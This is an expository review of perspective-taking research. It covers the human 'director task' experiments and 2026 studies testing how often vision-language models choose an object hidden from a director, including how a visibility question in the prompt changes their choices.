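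FANToM's strictest measure gives credit only if the model correctly answers every question about the same missed information. This pushes scores towards zero even for models that are right most of the time. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each of six questions right, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all six right only 26% of the time. At 60% per question, that falls to less than 5%. In practice mistakes tend to cluster, which raises these figures. The measure is reasonable for testing whether a model's answers are consistent, but a model that gets one question wrong in each set scores the same as one that understands nothing.

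In 2023, Kim and colleagues found that the best models then available did significantly worse than people, even when the models reasoned step by step in writing or had extra training on the task. The size of that gap is weak evidence about how current models perform.

The private/shared results depend heavily on the choice of measure. Chalamalasetti and colleagues also recorded how many episodes a model completed with every slot and every probe right. GPT-4 did this in about 4% of its episodes, although its quality score was 90.8. With the numbered letters, it gave every number correctly and made between one and two mistakes per episode on average, out of 110 probes, but it did not get everything right in any of the ten episodes.

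## Do people use what their partner can see?

Adults often use what their partner can see, but not reliably. In the director task, the best-known test, listeners in about a fifth of the critical trials reached for an object that they could tell the speaker couldn't see. Listeners make this error in about half of the trials in some versions of the task and almost never in others. Psychologists disagree about whether the task measures theory of mind.

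The private/shared game only requires a player to report what a partner knows. In the director task, a participant has to use that knowledge to interpret what the partner says, as Tom did when he passed Maria the white cup. Researchers now also give the task to vision-language models and judge them against the human results.

### The small candle

Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, seated two people, a director and a listener, on opposite sides of an upright grid with 16 slots, some of which held everyday objects. The director had a photograph showing where the objects should go and told the listener what to move. A few slots had no opening on the director's side, so only the listener could see into them. The director was a research assistant following a script, but the experimenters let listeners believe the roles were assigned at random.

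Listeners had two ways to learn what the director could see. The photograph showed the same slots blocked, which made it clear that only objects visible to both people were part of the game. The two players also swapped roles for one practice trial.

In one of the 12 arrangements, the grid held three candles of different sizes. Both people could see the two larger ones, but the smallest was in a slot blocked from the director's view. When the director said "Now put the small candle above it", he had to mean the medium-sized candle, because he didn't know about the smallest. A listener who picks the smallest candle makes an egocentric error, which means choosing the object that best fits the words from one's own view even though the speaker cannot know about it.

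Half the trials were controls, in which the blocked slot held something the instruction couldn't refer to, such as a toy monkey. They show how often people look at a blocked slot anyway. A headband camera tracked the listener's left eye from the moment the director named the object. The second experiment had 40 new listeners and almost the same design. In the table, "test" marks trials where the hidden object fitted the director's words.

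| Measure | Experiment 1, test | Experiment 1, control | Experiment 2, test | Experiment 2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the hidden object | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Total time looking at it (ms) | 420 | 178 | 452 | 106 |
| Median time to settle on the right object (ms) | 2,767 | 2,067 | 3,300 | 2,600 |
| Trials with a reach for the hidden object | 23% | 0% | 20% | one trial |

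The 20 listeners in the first experiment reached for the hidden object in about 28 of the 120 test trials. They corrected themselves in time in 6% of the trials, and picked the object up and moved it in 17%. On average, they first looked at the hidden object more than half a second before they first looked at the right one.

In the second experiment, listeners put the hidden objects into the blocked slots themselves, yet they still reached for a hidden object on 20% of the test trials. In the five seconds before the critical instruction, they looked more at the objects both people could see, so they seem to have been preparing to choose among those, but they considered the hidden object once they heard the instruction.

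Listeners may have glanced at the smallest candle only because it looked like the right one, or because they thought the director could somehow know about it. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, tried to rule out both of these innocent explanations. According to Barr's later review, *Visual world studies of conversational perspective taking*, listeners again hid the objects themselves, and they put the critical one in a bag so that they couldn't see it either. They still looked at it longer than at an object that didn't fit the words, and they chose it about 20% of the time.

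In another experiment from the same study, some listeners believed that the director was wrong about what the slot held, for example that the director expected a toy truck when the slot held a small candle. This should have made the difference in knowledge more obvious, but these listeners were no less egocentric than those who thought the director simply didn't know. Keysar, Lin and Barr conclude that adults don't reliably use their theory of mind to interpret what other people do, even though children have a similar ability by the age of six.

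### What listeners do before they choose

Clark and Carlson proposed in 1981 that listeners look for a speaker's meaning only within common ground. These experiments rule that out for simple descriptions, because a listener who searched only common ground would not look at the smallest candle any more than at the monkey. Psychologists have since argued about what listeners do instead.

Keysar and Barr think that people begin with their own view, then correct it if they have enough time and attention, an account known as perspective adjustment. A listener hears "the small candle", thinks of the smallest candle she can see, remembers that the director can't see it, and moves on to the next smallest. She makes an error if she skips the correction or makes it too late.

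The early experiments could not show that listeners start from their own view, because they compared a hidden candle with a hidden monkey. They needed to compare a hidden candle with an equally suitable one that both people could see. If listeners ignored the director's view at first, they would look at both candles equally. Keysar and colleagues acknowledged in 2000 that their results also fitted a partial constraint, in which knowing that an object is hidden makes a listener less likely to consider it but does not rule it out.

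Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell made the missing comparison in 2003 by making the competing object sometimes visible to both people and sometimes known only to the listener. From the earliest moments, listeners were more likely to look at an object in common ground than at one hidden from the speaker, but a hidden object identical to the target still distracted them. On this view, common ground constrains interpretation early, though not completely.

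Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008) tested the same idea using displays in which the hidden object didn't fit the description. Suppose a display has a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box, and a speaker begins "Pick up the big...". If both people can see everything, the listener has to wait for the noun. If the small box is hidden from the speaker, she sees only one box and has no reason to call it big, so she probably means the duck. In displays like this, listeners looked at the right object early. They had combined the meaning of "big" with what the speaker could see and worked out what she would have said if she had meant the box, much as hearers do in Grice's account.

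Barr thinks such results show less than they seem to. Listeners know which slots are blocked before anyone speaks, so they can favour the shared objects in advance. For example, they might look at a shared candle 20% of the time and a hidden one 5% of the time just before the instruction. If hearing "candle" adds 15 points to each, they will look at the shared candle more throughout, even though the word had the same effect on both. Barr reanalysed three studies, including the one by Hanna and colleagues, and found a similar sequence in each. Listeners anticipated a shared object, then the word drew their eyes regardless of common ground, and common ground sometimes had a further effect later. He concludes that people have access to common ground from the start but don't use it while processing the words.

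The duck experiment is harder to explain this way, because favouring the shared objects in advance doesn't reveal which one the speaker will mention. But a listener who was already ignoring the blocked slots would consider only one box and make the same guess.

Heller, Parisien and Stevenson (2016) suggested that listeners consider both views at once and give each a weight. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, build on this model, which for a listener amounts to:

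P(object) = w × P(object, given what both can see) + (1 − w) × P(object, given all that the listener can see)

The weight w ranges from 0, where a listener relies only on her own view, to 1, where she relies only on what the speaker can see. According to Hawkins and colleagues, a weight near the middle explains earlier results better than either extreme.

Suppose Tom's w is 0.5. When Maria asks for "the cup", the shared view gives the white cup a probability of 1, and his own view gives each cup 0.5, so he gives the white cup 0.75 and the blue one 0.25. With the candles, the shared view gives the medium-sized candle a probability of 1, but his own view gives the smallest a probability of 1, so he gives each of those two 0.5. The same person can therefore look much more egocentric with the candles than with the cups.

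Critics of the early experiments made a similar point, since the hidden object always fitted the words better than the right one. In reply, Barr cites a study in which the two objects fitted equally well but only one was in common ground. Even so, 65% of listeners asked at least once which object the speaker meant. This didn't hold for the study's Asian participants. Asking once in a whole experiment is also much weaker evidence of egocentrism than picking up the wrong object.

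The evidence seems to favour an early but incomplete effect of common ground. The weighting model fits this pattern well, but it doesn't explain what determines the weight, w, and if w is free to vary, the model can fit almost any error rate. The dispute with Barr is mainly about the first moments after a listener hears a word. Under every account still in contention, a listener can reach for the wrong candle.

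### Age, and a rule instead of a director

Young children make more egocentric errors than adults. Epley, Morewedge and Keysar gave both groups a version of the task in *Perspective taking in children and adults* (2004). The children, who averaged six years old, reached for the hidden object on 52% of trials and the adults on 24%, according to *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which uses these figures as a reference for models. Children and adults were equally quick to look at the hidden object, but children took longer to turn to the right one. The experimenters infer that adults haven't outgrown their initial egocentrism and are only better at correcting it. The study is good evidence that correction improves with age, but weaker evidence that adults begin by ignoring the speaker's view, because it used the same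 kind of design as the earlier studies and shares their limits.

The improvement continues into adulthood. Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore (2010) tested participants aged seven to 27 on a computer version of the task. Zhang and colleagues calculate the gap between how often participants of these ages could tell what the director saw and how often they acted on it. They put it at 72 percentage points at ages seven to nine, 59 at ages 14 to 17, and 44 in adults. Performance declines later in adulthood. Bradford, Brunsdon and Ferguson (2023) tested 265 people aged 20 to 86 and found that egocentric errors were stable until about age 37 and then increased.

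Much of the early improvement with age probably reflects a growing ability to follow instructions and ignore distractions, rather than a better understanding of other people. In a separate condition, Dumontheil and colleagues told participants to ignore any object in a slot with a grey background, without mentioning a director. This rule excluded the same objects as the director's view did. Scores on both versions improved at a similar rate from childhood to late adolescence. Older adolescents did as well as adults with the rule but worse than adults with the director.

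Apperly and colleagues (2010), in *Why are there limits on theory of mind use*, found that adults also made more errors when interpreting instructions from the speaker's perspective than when applying an arbitrary rule. In their other two experiments, switching between perspectives made no difference. They conclude that people switch perspectives efficiently, but that using what another person knows to interpret what she says takes effort.

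The extra errors with a director could instead come from the spatial reasoning involved. A grey background marks a slot directly, but to work out what the director can see, a participant has to consider which side of the grid the director is on and where the barriers are. Santiesteban and colleagues (2015) replaced the picture of the director with one of a camera, and both autistic and non-autistic adults did as well with the camera as with the director. The researchers argue that participants work out the spatial layout without thinking about anyone's mind.

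### Does the task measure theory of mind?

Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, objects that the camera comparison proves little, because the director in that study was only a picture. Participants had to pretend that the picture could see, as they did with the camera. Like Santiesteban and colleagues, though, she doubts that people need theory of mind to succeed in the usual task, since they can concentrate on the open slots.

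To test this, she had 21 pairs of students play on two computers. The follower saw four objects, one of them on a grey background. According to the instructions, the director couldn't see the object in the grey cell, which was true for the first half of the game. In some later trials, she secretly moved the director's grey cell. The follower might then see an orange fish on white and a blue fish on grey, while the director saw both fish and asked for "the orange fish". The director would have had little reason to mention the colour without seeing the blue fish.

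Every follower clicked on the right object every time. After the game, 16 of the 21 said they had suspected that the director could see the grey cell, and each gave examples of instructions that had made them suspicious. These 16 had looked at the grey cell less and less in the first half, then more again as the suspicious instructions came up. Four others had noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore the grey cell.

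Those four paid the least attention to what the director knew, but by the usual measures they would look like ideal perspective-takers, because the hidden object hardly distracted them. Followers who did think about the director looked at the hidden object more, so a glance at the smallest candle isn't always a sign of egocentrism.

This is a strong objection to treating a correct choice as evidence of theory of mind, but it explains the errors less convincingly. Someone tracking what the director knows has no reason to pick up a candle the director has never seen. It is also easy to keep track of everything in a four-cell grid with one grey cell, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would notice such clues in a grid with 16 slots and several barriers.

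Her other objection is that people normally know about more than they can see. A friend facing away from a bookshelf can still ask for a book on it. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, use this point to argue that what a speaker sees doesn't determine what her words refer to. Participants in the director task have to set this assumption aside. That may explain some errors, particularly in computer versions with brief instructions, but it hardly explains errors by listeners who had themselves just hidden the objects from the director.

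### Speakers who say too little

Hawkins and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the script. A director who can see that some slots are blocked knows that they may hold objects only the listener can see. A cooperative speaker would therefore say more than "the small candle", so a listener could reasonably expect a description that doesn't also fit an object hidden from the director.

They first tested whether speakers do this. In 83 pairs playing online, the speaker typed a description of one object in a 3 by 3 grid of coloured, textured shapes. On some trials, curtains hid two cells from the speaker. When the target was the only object of its shape that the speaker could see, speakers used 1.25 more words on average with curtains than without. They mostly added the texture, and sometimes the colour, although the shape alone distinguished the target from everything else in view. Adding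 a second visible object of the same shape led speakers to use only 0.56 more words.

They then repeated the 2003 task online with 116 pairs. In half of the arrangements, the original script's wording also fitted a hidden object. For example, a director who could see only a cassette would ask for "the tape" when a roll of tape was hidden behind a curtain. Some directors had to send the original wording, and others wrote their own. Listeners chose the hidden object on 51% of critical trials with the scripted wording and on 20% with the directors' own.

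Independent judges rated how well each description fitted the target and the hidden object. The scripted phrases fitted the hidden object at least as well as the target, while the directors' own phrases fitted the target much better, even though these directors didn't know what was hidden. The more a phrase favoured the target, the fewer errors listeners made (correlation −0.81). *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* reports a similar comparison and describes the apparent failures as successes.

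That seems too generous. The lower error rate with unscripted directors doesn't show that listeners took the director's perspective, because a clearer description also helps a listener who considers only her own view. And moving an object the speaker couldn't have meant is still an error. The experiments do show that relying on the speaker is usually sensible, and that the scripted task puts listeners in a situation where it fails.

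Hawkins and colleagues use this to explain what sets the weight in the earlier formula. They assume that considering a partner's view takes effort, and that each person puts in as much as seems worthwhile given what the other is likely to do. With a moderate penalty for effort, the best weights in their simulation were 0.33 for speakers and 0.55 for listeners. The theory also predicts that listeners will try harder once they discover that the speaker is unhelpful, and errors did fall from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. But players were told about each error and had to try again, so they may simply have learned to avoid the curtains.

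### What an adult's error shows

Egocentric errors are systematic. In the first of the 2000 experiments, nobody reached for the monkey, which the words didn't fit, so listeners who chose the hidden object did so because the words fitted it. A listener who picks up a candle that she has just hidden from the director almost certainly knows that he can't see it, but that knowledge didn't determine her choice. Her error is therefore evidence that she failed to use what she knows about her partner, and provides very little evidence about whether she can attribute knowledge to other people.

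This result doesn't show why the listener failed to use what the director could see. She may have started from her own view and corrected too late, given the director's view too little weight, been distracted by the smallest candle, or relied on him to give enough information. To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs further conditions, such as a rule that excludes the same objects, a competitor that both people can see, or a speaker who chooses his own words.

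A single error is also a poor measure of how well a person generally takes perspectives, because performance varies with the objects. In the study by Hawkins and colleagues, three of the eight object sets produced the great majority of errors when directors were unscripted. The worst set included two brushes so alike that hardly any extra detail from the director would have distinguished them.

There is no single human error rate to compare a model with. Barr reports that adults make errors on about 40–50% of critical trials in computer versions of the director task without feedback. In a pilot of the task with simple shapes, Hawkins and colleagues found that adult listeners almost never chose the hidden object, even when the speaker was deliberately ambiguous. A fair comparison therefore requires giving people and models the same displays and instructions.

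## Do vision-language models act on what a director can see?

Some do, but others pick an object the director can't see, and small changes to the prompt can greatly change how often they do. Three studies published in 2026 tested vision-language models on versions of the director task. In the latest, GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable widely available model, chose the hidden object in 2 of 800 replies. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper OpenAI model, chose it in 92% of replies to one prompt and 4% of replies to another that differed by a single question.

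### Hidden objects and left-right reversals

Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, used a 16-cell grid much like Keysar and colleagues' grid, in which opaque backs hide some cells from the director. The director asks for an item, such as the smallest star, and the model answers with a cell, such as C2. The study used 8,000 pictures and a text version of each, which listed what every cell held and marked the blocked cells.

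They tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025: o4-mini and o3, which reason at length before answering, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which do not.

The paper includes two versions of the instructions. In one, the director has never seen the grid and doesn't know where anything is. In the other, the director asks for an item they can see. In both versions, a hidden object is clearly the wrong choice.

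The grid tests two abilities. On hidden-object trials, the description also fits an object the director can't see, so the model has to rule that object out. On left-right trials, the director asks for the leftmost or rightmost item of some kind. The director faces the model, so "the rightmost book from my point of view" is the leftmost one from the model's side. On other left-right trials, the director says "from your point of view", so a model can't succeed by always swapping left and right.

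The table gives the percentage of correct answers, as estimated by the study's statistical models. The hidden-object columns leave out trials that required a left-right swap, and the left-right columns leave out trials in which a hidden object fitted the description.

| Model | No hidden object fits | A hidden object fits | Left or right, "your point of view" | Left or right, "my point of view" |
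|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 20% | 53% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 20% | 57% | 29% |
| o4-mini | 93% | 50% | 95% | 19% |
| o3 | 98% | 59% | 97% | 97% |

All four models did much worse when a hidden object fitted the description. Their left-right results varied more. o4-mini fell from 95% to 19% when the director switched to their own point of view, and its wrong answers often lay far towards its own left or right, as though the director stood beside it. GPT-4o-mini scored 1%, below the 6% expected from picking one of the 16 cells at random, so it was making a consistent mistake. o3 had no trouble with left and right but still failed about four in ten hidden-object trials, so a single score for "perspective taking" would combine two abilities, one of which a model can have without the other. The four models averaged 9% on trials that required both abilities and 86% on trials that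 required neither.

o3's success with left and right may come from a simple rule. The director always stands directly opposite, so swapping left and right is enough. In a separate task, Prunty and colleagues showed the models a person standing in a room with a symbol such as a 6 on the floor, and asked how it looked to that person. o3 was right 60% of the time when the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer and 72% when they faced nearly the opposite way, but only 33–37% at the angles in between. Prunty and colleagues infer that the reasoning models rely on mirroring instead of working out the view from each angle. Many other models make no adjustment at all. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 103 models on how a string of characters would look to a monkey in the picture, and 76% of the answers gave the string as the camera saw it.

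The reasoning models were worse at ignoring the hidden object when it fitted the director's words better than the right object did. When the director named a kind of object, such as "the red book", and a hidden object fitted too, o3 was right 72% of the time, compared with 54% when the director asked for the largest or smallest. The weighting account predicts the same pattern in people, with more errors on the candles than on Tom's two cups. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't show this pattern, but they did badly in both cases.

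Poor vision can't be the only cause of the failures, because models also struggled with the text version. It lists the objects and marks the blocked cells, so a model doesn't have to recognise a star or notice an opaque back. Models did better with text than with pictures, but when a hidden object fitted the description, their accuracy still fell from 95% to 42% with text and from 74% to 29% with pictures.

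Prunty and colleagues did not ask the models which objects the director could see, so a wrong answer could mean that the model never worked out the director's view or that it worked out the view but didn't use it.

### Reporting the director's view and acting on it

An August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues tested whether vision-language models act on what a director can see. Each of its 12 main scenes showed three blocks on a table, each with its own letter and colour, and a partition that hid one block from a director on the far side. In one scene, the partition hid the large block and the director asked the model to move "the largest block to the right". The right choice was the medium block, because it was the largest one the director could see.

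The models received three prompts for each scene. One asked which blocks the director could see. Another gave the director's request and asked which block to move. The third did both, asking first about visibility and then about the move. Each model answered every prompt three times, and the researchers took the majority result. The table shows how many of the 12 scenes each model got right.

| Model | Visible blocks, asked alone | Move, asked alone | Visible blocks, two-step prompt | Move, two-step prompt |
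|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All nine | 71.3% | 12.0% | 63.9% | 59.3% |

On average, the models correctly reported what the director saw in 71.3% of scenes but moved the right block in only 12.0%. Gemini 3.0 Pro accounts for nearly all of these successes. It moved the right block in every scene, while the other eight models together did so in one of 96. Guessing among three blocks would be right in four of 12 scenes on average, so the models that scored zero seem to have consistently chosen a wrong block. The wrong block was usually the hidden one, which the nine models chose in 78% of scenes.

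Asking models what the director could see before asking them to move a block raised four of them from 0 to between 8 and 12 correct moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.7 only from 1 to 2, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Opus seems to have failed to use the director's view, since it listed the visible blocks correctly in eight scenes but still moved the wrong block in at least six of them. GPT-5.4 may have scored 0 partly because it got the director's view wrong. It listed the visible blocks correctly in only three scenes in the two-step prompt, although it had managed ten when asked about visibility alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the right block in ten scenes but listed the blocks correctly in only seven, so a model doesn't need a perfect list to make the right move.

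Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models could see the blocks, compare their sizes and follow the request. In one control they removed the partition, and in another they moved the director to the model's side of the table. In both, the right choice was the largest or smallest block the model could see. All seven models they tested passed, scoring at least 11 of 12 in each control. They left out Qwen 3.5 Plus and Kimi K2.6 because those models were slow to respond.

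The control makes it unlikely that the zeros came from models misperceiving the blocks or misunderstanding "largest". But a model that ignored the director would also pass the control, so passing is not evidence that the models understood the partition. When the director sat on the model's side and could see everything, Claude Opus 4.7 listed the visible blocks correctly in only seven of 12 scenes, as if the partition still blocked the director's view.

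In a further test with four blocks, the models that had failed with three still almost always moved the wrong block. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failure is all-or-nothing and doesn't grow as the scene gets more crowded. That inference is weak, since a model that scores 0 of 12 with three blocks can't do worse with four. The two-step scores were high enough to fall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's dropped from ten to five.

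The study compares models with people by the gap between their scores for reporting the director's view and for moving the right block. The gap is about 44 points in adults. Kimi K2.6 comes closest to adults with a gap of 42, but only because it reported the director's view correctly in just five scenes and never moved the right block. The two scores are therefore much more informative than the gap.

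### When asking about visibility makes things worse

Guo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the August study, doubted that a correct report followed by a wrong move shows that a model fails to use what it knows, because asking for the report might itself affect the move. To test this, they wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for the visibility question.

The 160 main scenes each contain three or four numbered blocks, and the partition always hides the largest from the director. The prompt describes the table, the director and the partition, and explains that the model can see every block but the director can see only those with nothing in the way. Question A asks which numbered blocks the director can see. Question B says that the director tells the model to "move the largest block", and asks "Which number will you move?" The other prompt in the pair leaves out Question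 A. Each model answered each prompt five times per scene, giving 800 replies per model for each prompt.

Guo and colleagues tested seven GPT models, Grok 4.6, and two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B, but no models from Google or Anthropic. The table gives the percentage of replies that chose the hidden block and the percentage that chose the correct one, the largest block the director could see. The "rule" columns give the results when the prompt also included a statement about the director's knowledge.

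| Model | Hidden block, no visibility question | Hidden block, with question | Hidden block, with question and rule | Right block, no visibility question | Right block, with question | Right block, with question and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 93 | 80 | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 14 | 1 | 91 | 81 | 85 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 7 | 53 | 1 | 91 | 47 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4 | 92 | 2 | 91 | 6 | 70 |
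| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 | 82 | 2 | 60 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37 | 78 | 8 | 36 | 8 | 56 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25 | 42 | 3 | 65 | 51 | 87 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3 | 2 | not tested | 86 | 88 | not tested |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 21 | 20 | 18 | 56 | 56 | 44 |

With the visibility question, the six GPT models in the table chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often, and Qwen chose it 17 points more often. The question made no clear difference for Grok or Muse Glimmer. GPT-6 Astra isn't in the table because Guo and colleagues tested it only with the question. It chose the hidden block twice in 800 replies.

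This is strong evidence that the question changes what these models choose, because nothing else in the prompts differs. Some of the differences are small, though, and GPT-6 Sol's results for the same prompt varied by up to eight points between runs, so Guo and colleagues compared only prompts from the same run. For the GPT models, the "rule" columns come from a different run than the others.

Replacing the visibility question with one about how many blocks were on the table changed the GPT models' choices of the hidden block by at most five points, so asking just any question first doesn't produce the effect. Telling the model which blocks the director could see had a much smaller effect than asking, and raised choices of the hidden block only in GPT-6 Sol, by 21 points. In three GPT models, the visibility question still had a large effect when it came after the request or in a separate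 earlier message.

Errors in identifying the visible blocks don't explain the effect either. Models listed those blocks about as accurately when Question B asked "Which number does the director mean?" as when it asked which one the model would move. But Guo and colleagues tested three GPT models both with and without the visibility question, and including it made them choose the hidden block 49 to 88 points more often when Question B asked what they would move, compared with at most four points more often when it asked what the director meant.

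### Whose largest block?

Guo and colleagues' explanation is that the visibility question changes how the model understands the request. The model is asked first about the director's view and then about what "you" will move. It may take the second question as a new request and answer from its own view, in which the hidden block is the largest.

They compare this with a finding from survey research. If an interviewer introduces two questions together, one about a person's relationship and one about their life as a whole, people tend to answer the second as if it excluded the relationship, because they assume the interviewer doesn't want to hear the same thing twice. Grice described this kind of inference. On this account, the model may be reasoning sensibly about the experimenter's questions while getting the director's meaning wrong.

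Changes to the wording of Question B support the explanation. When it asked which number the director wanted the model to move, the six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 76 percentage points less often. When it asked which number was on the block that the model would move, four of them chose the hidden block 4 to 31 points more often. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna still chose the hidden block in 44% and 63% of replies when asked what the director wanted, so the wording explains only part of their errors.

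A model might also choose the hidden block because it believes the director knows about it, perhaps from having seen it earlier. Guo and colleagues tested this by asking which blocks the director knew were on the table instead of which ones the director could see. With this question, GPT-5.6 Terra chose the hidden block in 6% of replies, down from 92%. But GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna still chose it in 36–47% of the replies in which they had left it out of the blocks the director knew about, so a mistaken belief about the director's knowledge can't explain those choices. It might still explain the choices of the other three models, including Terra.

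### What the reasoning adds

The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer, which was available only for the two open-weight models. GPT-6 Astra sorted 4,800 of these texts by the rule the open-weight model had used to choose its block. Two people who didn't know the hypothesis sorted a sample of 36. One agreed with GPT-6 Astra on all 36, and the other on 34.

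Qwen's reasoning took "the largest block" to mean the largest in its own view in 39% of replies with the visibility question and in 12% without it. The reasons for choosing the hidden block changed too:

| Qwen3.8-27B | No visibility question | With visibility question |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that chose the hidden block | 199 | 334 |
| Its reasoning took the director to be able to see the block | 114 | 16 |
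| Its reasoning took the director to be unable to see it | 2 | 318 |
| Its reasoning left this open | 83 | 0 |

Without the question, Qwen usually chose the hidden block because it had misidentified what the director could see or hadn't reached a conclusion about it. With the question, it nearly always identified the block as hidden from the director but chose it anyway. Adding the question almost eliminated the first kind of mistake but produced many more of the second.

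This is good evidence of what Qwen wrote but weaker evidence of why it chose as it did, because, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, a model's written reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer. It is weaker still as evidence about the GPT models, for which the effect was largest and no reasoning was available. Qwen also behaved differently from them in other tests. For example, asking the visibility question in a separate first message made Qwen choose the hidden block less often but made three GPT models choose it more often. The evidence for the explanation of the GPT models' choices therefore comes mostly from the changes to the wording.

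Muse Glimmer fails in a simpler way. In 160 of the 163 replies where it chose the hidden block after the visibility question, its reasoning wrongly treated that block as visible to the director. These errors came from misjudging what the partition blocked, so how the model interpreted the request hardly matters.

### Telling the model what the director means

The original prompt doesn't say that the director is unaware of the hidden block, or that their words can't refer to it. Guo and colleagues added a sentence saying both, which the table calls the rule. With the rule, fewer than 1% of replies listed the visible blocks correctly but chose the hidden one. Without it, the six GPT models did this in 11–83% of replies in the same runs. The visibility question also mattered much less with the rule, changing results for the three models tested by no more than about three points.

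Both parts of the sentence helped. When the prompt said only that the director didn't know about the hidden blocks, GPT-5.6 Luna still combined a correct list with the hidden block in 16% of replies. When it said only that the director's words referred to visible blocks, GPT-6 Luna did so in 11%.

The models still made other mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra chose the right block in only 70% of replies with the rule, compared with 91% when given neither the rule nor the visibility question. In most of their remaining errors, the GPT models chose the visible block with the largest digit, so they seem to have sometimes taken "largest" to mean the biggest number. Using colours or letters instead of digits would remove this confusion.

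The rule is useful for checking whether a model can follow an unambiguous request, but it removes much of what the director task tests in people. Tom had to work out for himself that Maria couldn't mean the blue cup. A model that has read the rule only needs to apply it, much as Dumontheil and colleagues' participants did when they were told to ignore objects on a grey background. The prompt with neither the rule nor the visibility question gives better evidence that models can make the inference themselves. With that prompt, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra all chose the right block more than 90% of the time. Even so, it pointed them towards the director's view by explaining when the director could see a block.

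### Why the same question helped in one study and hurt in the other

Asking which blocks the director could see raised the share of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3% in August and lowered it for most of the models tested in the later study. The prompts asked nearly the same thing but differed in several ways:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the blocks | A letter and a colour | A digit |
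| Hidden block | The largest or the smallest, depending on the request | The largest |
| Director's request | Move the largest (or smallest) block to the right | Move the largest block |
| Question about the move | Which block to move, with a colour word as the answer | Which number "you" will move |
| Visibility question | Which blocks the director can see, as the first of two steps | Which numbered blocks the director can see, as Question A |
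| Reasoning | No chain of thought for the direct question about the move | Medium reasoning setting |

Both studies tested GPT-5.5, and their results were similar when the prompt included the visibility question. The model chose the right block in 10 of 12 scenes (83%) in August and in 80% of replies in the later study. The results differed when the prompt left the question out. GPT-5.5 then chose the right block in none of the 12 scenes in August but in 93% of replies in the later study.

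Reasoning may explain much of that difference. A model that answers at once may choose the block that best fits the words, and the visibility question makes it write down the director's view first. A model that reasons before answering often works out the director's view without being asked, as Qwen did in 751 of 800 replies to the prompt without the question. The question then adds little and may only change how the model understands the request. Qwen's two kinds of mistake fit this account, since the question helped it judge what the director could see but also made it more likely to disregard the director's view.

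Guo and colleagues list the labels, scenes and wording as possible causes but don't propose this explanation, and they conclude that their data don't show which cause matters. Their prompt also explains when the director can see a block, which may be enough to make models take the director's view into account, while Zhang and colleagues describe their direct question only in outline. Testing the same models on both sets of prompts, with and without reasoning, would help to identify the cause.

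A model's accuracy without the question also limits how much the question can change it. Eight of the nine models in August made almost no correct moves without the question, so their accuracy could hardly fall, and the best models in the later study had little room to improve. But GPT-6 Luna, which had plenty of room to improve, chose the right block in 36% of replies without the question and only 8% with it.

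A similar pattern appears in text. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, used SimpleToM, a set of short stories with questions about what a character knows, what they will do next, and whether their behaviour is reasonable. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge but only 28.9% of those about what the character will do next, where chance is 50%. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the latter score to 63.2%. Showing it answered examples improved these predictions by about as much, but its score on whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

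The ambiguity that Guo and colleagues found can't explain every failure in these studies. Prunty and colleagues' instructions ruled out the hidden object, and models from 2024 and 2025 still often chose wrongly. But the study's figures are for overall accuracy, so they don't show how many of the wrong answers were hidden objects.

### Beyond blocks on a table

*SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) is a broader test, with models that include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It uses pictures and videos from simulated homes, where a partner's knowledge depends on where they have been as well as what they can see now. In one example, the model has seen four books but its partner has seen only two, and the partner asks for "the book on the table". The model has to work out which books the partner has seen.

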